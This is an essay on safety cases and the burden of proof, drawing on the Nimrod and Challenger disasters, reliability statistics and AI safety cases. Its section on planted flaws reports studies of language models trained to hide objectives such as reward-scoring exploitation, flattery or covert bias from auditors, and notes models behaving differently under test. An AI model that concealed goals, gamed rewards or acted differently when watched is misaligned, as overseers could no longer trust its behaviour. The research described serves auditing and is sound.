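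A decision-maker who enforced the formal rule would make the developer pay the £20 million, restrict the system's use, or find evidence to resolve the doubt. That is a lot to ask because of a 5% suspicion, and it is easier to ask the reviewer for more evidence. The reviewer can rarely provide it, because the developer has the test rigs, the data and most of the people who understand the design.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

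On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from the modification for air-to-air refuelling, and that XV230 would not have been lost.

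The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case were supposed to establish that the aircraft was safe, but they started by assuming it was, and the work became a paperwork exercise. An engineer who suspected that the hot-air duct was dangerous would have had to argue against the aircraft's 30-year record.

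Thirty years of service is evidence of safety, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the inquiry, lists three design flaws without which the fire might not have happened, dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989. When BAE finished the safety case in 2005, the aircraft had therefore flown with all three flaws for at most 16 years. The aircraft was also ageing, and Haddon-Cave (2017), in a speech to the nuclear industry, listed the neglect of ageing among the failings of military safety cases, along with "prior assumptions of safety" and audits that covered only process.

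Haddon-Cave's inquiry was done knowing where the fire started, so claims about what a better safety case would have found call for some caution. But his criticism that BAE presented the job as complete with many hazards still marked "open" or "unclassified" does not depend on hindsight. If the developer bears the burden of proof, an open hazard counts against approval until somebody closes it.

### The night before the Challenger launch

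NASA's space shuttle had no safety case in the British sense, but NASA expected its contractors to show before each launch that their hardware was ready to fly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to be well below freezing. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and cold rubber is slow to spring into place. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had leaked past the rings on that flight than on any other. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F.

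NASA's managers challenged the data because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which made the link with cold seem doubtful. Thiokol asked for a break in the call. Its senior managers used the break to overrule the engineers, and the company withdrew its objection to the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew.

Several people on the call testified to the presidential commission under William Rogers, which reported later that year. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said it had been up to them to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", which he said reversed the usual position. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, had first supported the engineers and then changed his mind. He told the commission that the company had always had to convince NASA it was ready to fly, but this time it had found itself trying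 to prove that the booster would not work.

Better evidence was available that night, but nobody had put it together. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and among those flights the effect of temperature is hard to see. The commission added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is

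(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the case a little, because the commission could see the results when it chose where to divide warm from cold.

Even this comparison might not have been enough. It shows that cold damages seals, but every shuttle with damaged seals had come home, so the engineers couldn't have proved that the booster would fail. NASA couldn't have proved that it would work either, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. With such weak evidence, the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

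### Arguing towards a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage errors of this kind. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, summarises her criticisms. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. They also often start once the system is complete, when it is too late to influence the design and there is more pressure for a favourable answer. The resulting document may do little more than satisfy the requirement to have a safety case.

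Some others in her field think she overstates the problem. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that developers always produce safety cases at the end of development, though they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Late safety cases are still common, for instance when a developer builds a new system from ready-made components or puts an old one to a new use.

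The Nimrod case suggests that bias can do great damage regardless of timing. The aircraft's safety case came about 30 years too late to shape the original design, but until September 2006 the Ministry of Defence could still have modified the aircraft or stopped refuelling it in flight. No document gave it a reason to do either. A late safety case can still be useful if the people writing it are willing to find something wrong.

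### Searching for defeaters

Requiring a record of faults is one way to make a safety case's authors look for them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that every safety case include a thorough search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report of a fuel leak when the claim is that the pipes don't leak. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the Nimrod's modifications undercut its service record as evidence of safety, since many of its 30 years of flying came before them.

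Bloomfield and Rushby also ask authors to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend is

(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c)),

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e|not c) is its probability if c is false. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and evidence near zero is worthless. Suppose an aircraft with no serious fire risk had a 95% chance of flying for 30 years without a disaster, and an aircraft with a hidden fire risk had a 70% chance. (Both figures are invented.) The measure is then 0.25/1.65, or about 0.15, which is weak support for a claim that everyone treated as settled. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting actual numbers on most evidence, because a rough comparison is usually enough to reveal the problem.

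*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a prototype program, Clarissa, in which anyone reviewing the safety case can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of it. The affected claim then changes from "true" to "unsupported", as does every claim that depends on it, even if the reviewer has given no argument for the doubt. If the safety case's authors refute the defeater, the claim recovers. If they can't, the claim stays unsupported, but it does not become false, because a hole in an argument doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. They must then change the argument or the system, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

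These rules put the burden back on the developer. A security officer who suspects that some folder on the shared drive has the wrong permissions could mark the claim about permissions as doubtful without finding the folder. But because a full refutation can be tedious, Bloomfield and Rushby let authors who are satisfied that a defeater is wrong mark it "addressed" with a written explanation. People on a project that already assumes its aircraft is safe might be satisfied very easily.

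The risks from doubts accepted one at a time also add up, which Bloomfield and Rushby express as a formula. If the rest of the argument is sound, the top claim can be false only if at least one of the remaining doubts is justified, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a safety case's authors accept 20 doubts and give each a 0.5% chance of being justified. Each looks negligible, but together they allow up to a 10% chance that the top claim is false, which is far too high if the required probability of safety is 99%. The formula also assumes that the safety case's authors have identified every doubt, which nobody can be sure of.

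### Making the opposite case

A developer can go further and pay a second team to argue that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby call the result a countercase. The second team can begin by inverting the original safety case, attacking its claims and arguing that the problems it lists as solved remain. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

Sceptics who prepare a countercase still have to prove something, but they get the time and data to do it. The engineers at Thiokol had a few hours to prepare their charts. A team with a month and full access to the flight records would probably have noticed the 20 warm flights.

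If the team writing the countercase works from the original safety case, it may share the authors' blind spots. If it starts afresh, Bloomfield and Rushby warn, its argument may be so different that its objections miss the point. They suggest that several teams could instead argue for different but related claims, for example about how the system behaves in another environment. In 2020 they still considered countercases a novel part of their approach and said experience would have to show whether they are useful.

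A countercase could also make matters worse if it fails, because the developer may present the failure as proof of safety even though the second team may only have lacked time or skill. The same weakness affects eliminative argumentation, a method that lists the ways a system could be unsafe and tries to rule out each one. Some engineers report using it successfully on real systems. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that any argument over a list of hazards shows only that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. If the list is incomplete, the system could still be unsafe even after engineers rule out everything on it.

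### Reviewers and risk cases

Independent review is the most familiar defence against a biased author. Bloomfield and Rushby value competent outside reviewers but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser throughout, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for signing off BAE's work without checking it properly. An outside reviewer can still share the project team's assumptions or want the next contract.

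One modest improvement is to make reviewers explain their approval. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend ending each review with a "sentencing statement", in which the reviewers describe their understanding of the system, their opinion of the safety case and their decision. A reviewer who hasn't read the reports would find that hard to write. The statement also makes approval depend on stated reasons, so nobody can treat a lack of objections as consent.

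Haddon-Cave also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to manage risk and not to assume safety. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He included "home-grown" in response to the practice of giving the work to contractors, which left out the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

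Haddon-Cave later told an oil industry conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The new name, "risk cases", seems to have been an exception. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. His criticisms of safety cases have had more lasting influence. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes an appendix on the Nimrod's "shortcomings and traps" in its guide for inspectors. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed six British industries and reached a conclusion close to his, suggesting that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to show a regulator that those risks are acceptable.

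In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, writing about advanced AI, used "risk case" in a new sense, for a document that argues against the developer's safety case, and suggested that decision-makers review the two together. Feakins and colleagues object that industry has already rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but it does little to weaken Clymer's proposal. His risk case is a countercase under another name, and the Ministry's decision not to rename its safety cases is little evidence of whether countercases work.

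A new name alone is unlikely to shift the burden of proof. If BAE had written a "risk case" with the same staff, deadline and belief that the aircraft was safe, it would probably have missed the same duct.

### Challenging each step as it is written

Hawkins thinks better habits would do more good than new notations or software. His method has six stages. In the first four, the author writes one level of the argument, looks for serious challenges to it, decides how to answer each and carries out the answers before writing the next level. Independent reviewers examine the result in the fifth stage, and in the sixth the operator keeps it up to date for as long as the system is in use.

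His example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the first level of argument covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. He raises five challenges before going further.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Add an argument about how engineers write and check the document |
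| Users may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Users may not follow the user's guide | Require training and independent audits once the pump is in use |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Justify how the team compiled the list, and set up a way for users to report new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to their materials | Add the hazard to the list, and a new claim about it to the argument |

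The allergy challenge is the only one that adds a hazard to the argument, and the author learned of the allergy from other pumps. Someone who studied only this pump's design documents could easily have missed it. The developer can still choose a different material, because the argument is only one level deep and the design is, ideally, no further along. Hawkins lists changing the system as a possible answer to a challenge, but it is practical only if the challenge comes early.

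He advises authors to record the challenges they have defeated, so that a later reader with the same worry can see that someone has dealt with it. With simple software, readers could hide the record when they want to follow the main argument.

The method's weak point is that the developers challenge their own argument. Hawkins tells them to be "reasonable and proportionate" and to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the argument, which is sensible, since a team could otherwise raise objections forever. But the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case would have thought it reasonable and proportionate to ignore the duct. The independent review in stage 5 offers some protection if it is done better than QinetiQ's was. Hawkins has illustrated the method only on a simplified pump and leaves tests on complete systems, by other people, for later.

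### Does any of this work?

Nobody knows how well these remedies work, partly because nobody knows how well safety cases work without them. Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether the effort that goes into a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study of the question, by David Rinehart and two colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Other reports, which Habli and colleagues call "little more than detailed anecdotes", describe successful large projects that happened to use safety cases.

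They also think researchers should have been asking whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and where, when and how, instead of whether they have an effect. Almost any safety activity has some effect, if only by using up money and attention, so finding one isn't very informative. The people who evaluate safety cases have therefore made the same mistake as an assessor who checks one design without asking about any other.

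Habli and colleagues sketch a study comparing three methods of justifying the safety of aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that the airliner software guidelines require. Developers would use one or more of these methods, and researchers would interview and observe the engineers to find out whether they came to understand the dangers better. The researchers would then count the safety incidents that the software caused over five years. The benefit of a clearer argument might depend on the system, with almost none for conventional wheel brakes but a lot for software that steers an aircraft along the taxiway without a pilot.

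Habli and colleagues admit that no company is likely to pay to assure the same system several times. They recommend more case studies in real projects and testing rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour, including unfavourable ones. Such studies could show whether safety-case authors who search for defeaters change the design more often. Showing that fewer people die would be much harder because these accidents are so rare.

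### Safety cases for AI that start at the end

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that safety cases for frontier AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. He wants AI companies to focus on collecting evidence and to publish reports on the risks they find. Having to argue for safety gives a company a reason to overlook bad news, but it can report whatever it finds if it only has to estimate the risk.

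Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case already does what Greenblatt asks, since it collects evidence about risk throughout development. They see his complaint as a version of safety engineers' long-standing complaint about "paper safety", the production of documents that merely confirm what their authors already believe. This is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't fully answer him. The Nimrod safety case came from an experienced manufacturer in a country that had used safety cases for decades, and it still went wrong in the way he fears.

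His alternative is also incomplete. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% doesn't settle whether the company may go ahead, or who loses if the estimate is disputed. Someone still has to set an acceptance threshold and assign the burden of proof. If the company published a risk report and left the decision to somebody else, it might be less tempted to understate the risk, but some temptation would remain as long as it wanted permission.

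Feakins and colleagues object that in much of the literature on AI safety cases, the developer trains a model, tests it shortly before release and concludes that it is safe because the tests found no serious problem. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on deployment decisions, though they say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where engineers think an aircraft is safe because of choices they made throughout its design, not because it did not crash in tests. When a failure is rare, tests that don't find it are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

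When a developer's main evidence for safety is that nobody has found a fault, sceptics face the same burden as the Thiokol engineers, because they can answer only by finding one. If the main evidence is a reason to expect safety, sceptics can challenge that reason instead. For example, a critic of the file assistant's safety case could question whether the operating system really prevents the assistant from writing to files, without having seen a deleted file.

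It is less clear that AI developers have such reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a safety case can only set out reasons for safety that were part of the design. Authors who start a safety case late have to work out why an existing system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that this may be impossible for systems based on machine learning, which lack the kind of structure that would explain it. If so, starting earlier will help less than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

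Starting the safety case earlier would at least give the developer more to choose from. Suppose a company worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Before training, it can compare a model trained on all the available text with one trained on text that leaves out the most dangerous material. After training, it can still teach the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that check its answers, or limit who may use it. But if it trained on everything, it would have to repeat the most expensive part of the work to get a model trained on safer text. An author who begins the safety case after training can compare the finished model with the same model behind stronger filters, or with no release, but has no second model to test. Unless somebody wrote down why the company chose its training data, there may be no record that it had a choice.

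## How much can tests of a single system prove?

When a developer begins the safety case with a finished system, much of the evidence will be a record of tests in which nothing went wrong. What such a record proves depends first on how long it is. Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is

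(1 − p)^n.

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. A system that has passed 3,000 trials may therefore still fail once in 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. The file assistant answered 5,000 test questions without a leak, so its leak rate could still be 3 in 5,000, or 60 leaks in the 100,000 questions its users ask each year.

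If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests. The approval formula uses the probability that the system is safe, which can't be calculated from the rule of three alone.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that nobody changes the system afterwards and that the testers notice every failure. Independence is another strong assumption. If a tester produces 3,000 questions by writing ten versions of each of 300 questions, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this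 by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another as a separate unknown.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

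This is the best case, because by the same statistics a single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting a ceiling on it, would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing a lower death rate also takes more driving, so a developer who wanted to show that its cars were ten times as safe as human drivers would need 2.75 billion miles without a death.

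Test driving can settle questions about more common harms. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. But a car could be good at avoiding minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people, so a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths.

The human death rate gives the assessor something to compare the car with, but it is a fixed number here, and only the car is on trial. (A non-inferiority test, which asks whether a new system is worse than an old one by more than a set margin, would need data on both.)

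### A billion hours without a failure

The requirements for airliners are much stricter. American guidance sets a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, a system failing at that rate would have about a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each aircraft has many such systems.

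By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a target about ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

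As a shortcut, engineers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of time, possibly hours. After 130 failures, it was 1,054. The testers had run the system nearly 12 times as long to make it less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

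Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes in the difficult parts. Butler and Finelli suppose that joint failures instead happen once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal none of them, and a tester who took this as proof of independence would think the system was over 300 times as safe as it was. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

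Cheaper computing has made it easier to run many trials. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper after 20 years and accepted that engineers could now simulate very long periods of testing. The main doubt is then about the simulation and the "test oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle accepts a dangerous output as correct, even a billion simulated hours will not reveal the mistake.

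A more practical response is to require less reliability from any one system. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes 30,000 trials without a failure. This is feasible for a simple shutdown system, and separate safety mechanisms can provide the rest of the protection. But by 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that requirements were becoming stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

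Airliner software has a very good accident record, as Rushby noted, although nobody could have proved in advance by testing that it would. The software guidelines set no numerical requirement for the probability of errors, because a search for ways to estimate it had found no trusted method. Littlewood and Strigini were harsh about the result in their 1993 paper. They wrote that regulators wanted a very low failure probability, couldn't verify it, and accepted a different kind of evidence that fell short. Some engineers have since cited the same arithmetic to defend that practice, arguing that nobody should have to prove the impossible. This is fair to the developer, but it leaves passengers with a risk of unknown size until the aircraft has flown for many years.

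### Starting with some confidence in the design

Testers usually have some opinion of a system's reliability before they test it. Without one, they would learn very slowly. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior opinion who watches a system run for some time without failing. That observer should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, a tester must have believed roughly that before the test began.

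Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier beliefs with test results. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates and updates it as results arrive. Few engineers could honestly specify the whole distribution. They might only be able to say they are 80% confident the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many distributions fit that statement, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the choice among them can determine the conclusion.

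Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply a cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference, to self-driving cars. The assessor states only as much as the evidence supports, and the method then uses whichever compatible distribution is least favourable to the car. Let p be the highest acceptable death rate per mile and ε a much lower rate that the engineers aimed for. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road tests, that they achieved it. With a clean record, the least favourable possibility is that the car's rate is exactly ε if the engineers succeeded, and just above p if they didn't, where the fault is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is

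θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Take p to be the human death rate and ε to be a hundredth of it. The distance that the cars must drive then depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before road tests (θ) | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the developer needs no road tests because the assessor was already convinced. Skipping the tests is legitimate if the assessor's initial confidence was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, or from checks on a simple emergency system that stops the car when the main software goes wrong.

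But the proof of safety now depends heavily on the initial confidence. Suppose the developer sets θ at 90% and a sceptic sets it at 50%. After 69 million clean miles, the developer is 95% confident and the sceptic is only 68% confident. They accept the same road-test results but disagree about what the developer did beforehand, and the sceptic may have seen very little of that.

Zhao and colleagues would base θ on history: of the similar systems that engineers checked in similar ways, how many turned out to have no safety faults after long use? Littlewood and Strigini supply a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed next time is

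(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Eight successes justify a θ of 90%, and 98 justify 99%. A success is a system that proved as safe as required, and establishing that may take decades of service. The new system also has to resemble the old ones, and in 1993 nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A developer with a few good products and a new kind of system will struggle to justify a θ of 90% in this way.

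Bloomfield and Rushby base this confidence on the safety case. If a sound argument gives good reason to think that the design has no serious faults, a moderate amount of testing can add to that confidence. The approach suits systems whose engineers can explain why they are safe, but it is only as good as the argument. The people who believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would have chosen a very high θ, and the formula would then have required hardly any testing.

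The confidence also has to hold when the system changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that carries evidence over from one version of a car's software to the next, assuming the update improved it. Other researchers have linked the method to gradual deployment, in which the operator limits early risk while safe driving adds evidence. This is a sensible way to get more data than testing allows, although it exposes the first passengers and pedestrians to a system that is still being tested.

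### Would the test have found the fault?

A long record of passed tests provides little evidence against a fault that the tests can't detect. The testers may never create the conditions in which the fault appears, or they may not recognise a bad result. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it finds a fault that is present.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw, and the test never flags a sound system. If the test's sensitivity is 50%, 100 flawed systems will pass along with the 800 sound ones, so the chance that a system that passed has the flaw is 100/900, or about 11%. If the sensitivity is 95%, only 10 flawed systems will pass, and the chance falls to 10/810, or about 1.2%. If the test detects nothing, the chance stays at 20%.

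In all three cases the report reads "no flaw found". An assessor who doesn't know the test's sensitivity can't tell whether the risk has fallen from 20% to 1.2% or has not fallen at all. An assessor who requires a 99% probability of safety needs a sensitivity of about 96% in this example, so even the better test is not enough.

Laboratories address the problem with positive controls, which are cases with a known fault. A technician who tests drinking water for bacteria can also test a sample to which a colleague has added bacteria. If the test finds nothing in that sample, its clean results for the other samples are not evidence that they are free of bacteria. A regulator could check its reviewers in the same way, by planting an error in a safety case and seeing which of them find it.

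A few controls don't prove much, however. Suppose a team plants ten flaws and the test finds eight. The natural estimate of its sensitivity is 80%, but a test with a sensitivity of only 49% would find at least eight about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 49%, so the assessor can't exclude the 11% risk in the example. Finding all ten would raise the bound only to 74%. Applying the rule of three to misses shows that raising it to 95% would take about 59 planted flaws, all of them found.

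Flaws planted to check a test must also be as hard to find as real ones. People can only plant flaws they know about, so they will tend to choose ones that somebody has already thought of. A test that finds those may still miss a flaw that nobody has imagined.

### Hunting for planted flaws in AI models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a trial of this kind on a language model. They trained it to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and then not to reveal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

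Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the sample is tiny. If each team is a separate trial, the lower bound on sensitivity is about 25%. All four teams also examined the same model with the same flaw, so we can't infer how they would do with a different model or flaw.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of controls. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained copies of the same language model to have them. Some copies learned a behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which produced 56 models in total.

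The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model under test at length and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The average success rate was 51% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger form of training against confession.

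If those figures were the sensitivity of a real audit and the prior chance of a flaw were 20%, a clean result would lower that chance to about 11% in the first group and about 16% in the second. An assessor with a newly trained model doesn't know which group it resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that they don't know either, and they recommend testing audit methods on many kinds of model.

The choice of tools also made a large difference. In one easy-to-audit model, the auditor discovered a planted hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation, but in 15 with a tool that began the model's answers in many different ways. Extra tools could also mislead the auditor. One that was supposed to make models more honest caused them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the overall success rate dropped from 36% to 22%. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 additional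 tools made the results worse.

These results may understate or overstate how well real audits would work. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger auditor, or a team of people, might find more. But a real auditor won't usually get ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The planted behaviours came from brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces in a model than a fault that developed gradually. Successes with known behaviours also don't measure how often an auditor would miss a fault that no researcher had thought to plant.

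A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given this ability. These experiments show that the problem is possible, but not how common it is.

### The designs that failed

An assessor can draw the wrong conclusion from a test even when its sensitivity is known and the developer reports the result honestly. Suppose a developer builds ten unsafe designs, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If one does, the developer can submit it with an accurate test report. The assessor sees only that design and the result of a test that one unsafe design in 20 would pass.

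The missing failures can reverse the verdict. Suppose an assessor thinks two kinds of developer are equally likely: one whose designs are all safe and always pass, and one whose designs are all unsafe and pass 5% of the time.

| What the assessor knows | Chance that the submitted design is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The developer built one design, and it passed | 0.05/1.05, or about 5% |
| The developer could build up to ten and submit the first that passed | 0.40/1.40, or about 29% |
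| Nine designs failed before this one passed | 100% |

The certainty in the last row comes from the assumption that safe designs never fail. Real developers produce a mixture of safe and unsafe designs, and real tests sometimes reject safe ones. But in the example, the surviving design's file is identical in all three cases, so assessors couldn't use it to tell which case they were in, however carefully they read it.

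An engineer who finds a fault, understands its cause and removes it has improved the design, and the developer should not be punished for testing thoroughly. The disclosure should therefore include why each design failed and what the developer changed. An earlier failure counts less against the final design if the engineers can explain how they removed the cause than if they merely adjusted the design until it passed the test. Even a good repair needs new tests, because Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

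An assessor can also give the survivor a second test that the developer has not seen. If an unsafe design again has a 5% chance of passing, the overall chance that the developer gets an unsafe design approved falls from 40% to 2%. The two tests have to be genuinely different, though. A design that passed the first because of a blind spot in the method will probably pass the second if it has the same blind spot. (Picking the best scorer out of several designs also tends to exaggerate how good it is, which causes trouble in comparisons.)

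An AI developer can create this problem without meaning to deceive anyone. It may train many versions of a model, drop the ones that do badly in safety tests, and consider this normal development. The staff who write the safety case may not know how many versions there were. If the developer had to register each version before testing it, the assessor could at least count the missing reports.

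## How does a comparative safety argument work?

The top claim of a comparative safety argument is that the new system is at least as safe as a comparator, which may be another system, an earlier version or the way people do the job now. The argument is meant to show whether people would be better off with something else. Even an assessor who has seen every discarded version can't tell that from one system's test results.

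Suppose the engineering firm wants to replace version 3 of its file assistant with version 4. Both versions occasionally quote the wrong figure from a document, such as the load limit of a beam, and the directors want to know that version 4 does so no more often. The argument has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a comparator and justifies the choice. Version 3 is a natural one, because employees use it now and the directors approved it.
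2. The developer matches the task and the setting, so both versions answer the same kinds of question about the same shared drive.
3. Before testing starts, the developer fixes the measure and the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest amount by which the new system may be worse and still pass. Here the measure is the share of answers with a wrong figure, and the margin is 1 percentage point.
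4. Testers run both versions and score them in the same way, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer.
5. The developer calculates an upper bound on the difference between the two failure rates. The claim succeeds only if that bound is below the margin.

People who write safety cases often neglect the comparator and the margin. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Comparative claims in these studies often named a baseline without specifying whether anyone had assessed its safety, or how much worse than the baseline would be too much.

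The comparator's safety matters because the result is only relative. If version 3 gives wrong figures 2% of the time, a pass supports the claim that version 4 does so at most 3% of the time. Whether 3% is safe enough needs a separate argument, and if nobody made one for version 3, the comparison can't supply it.

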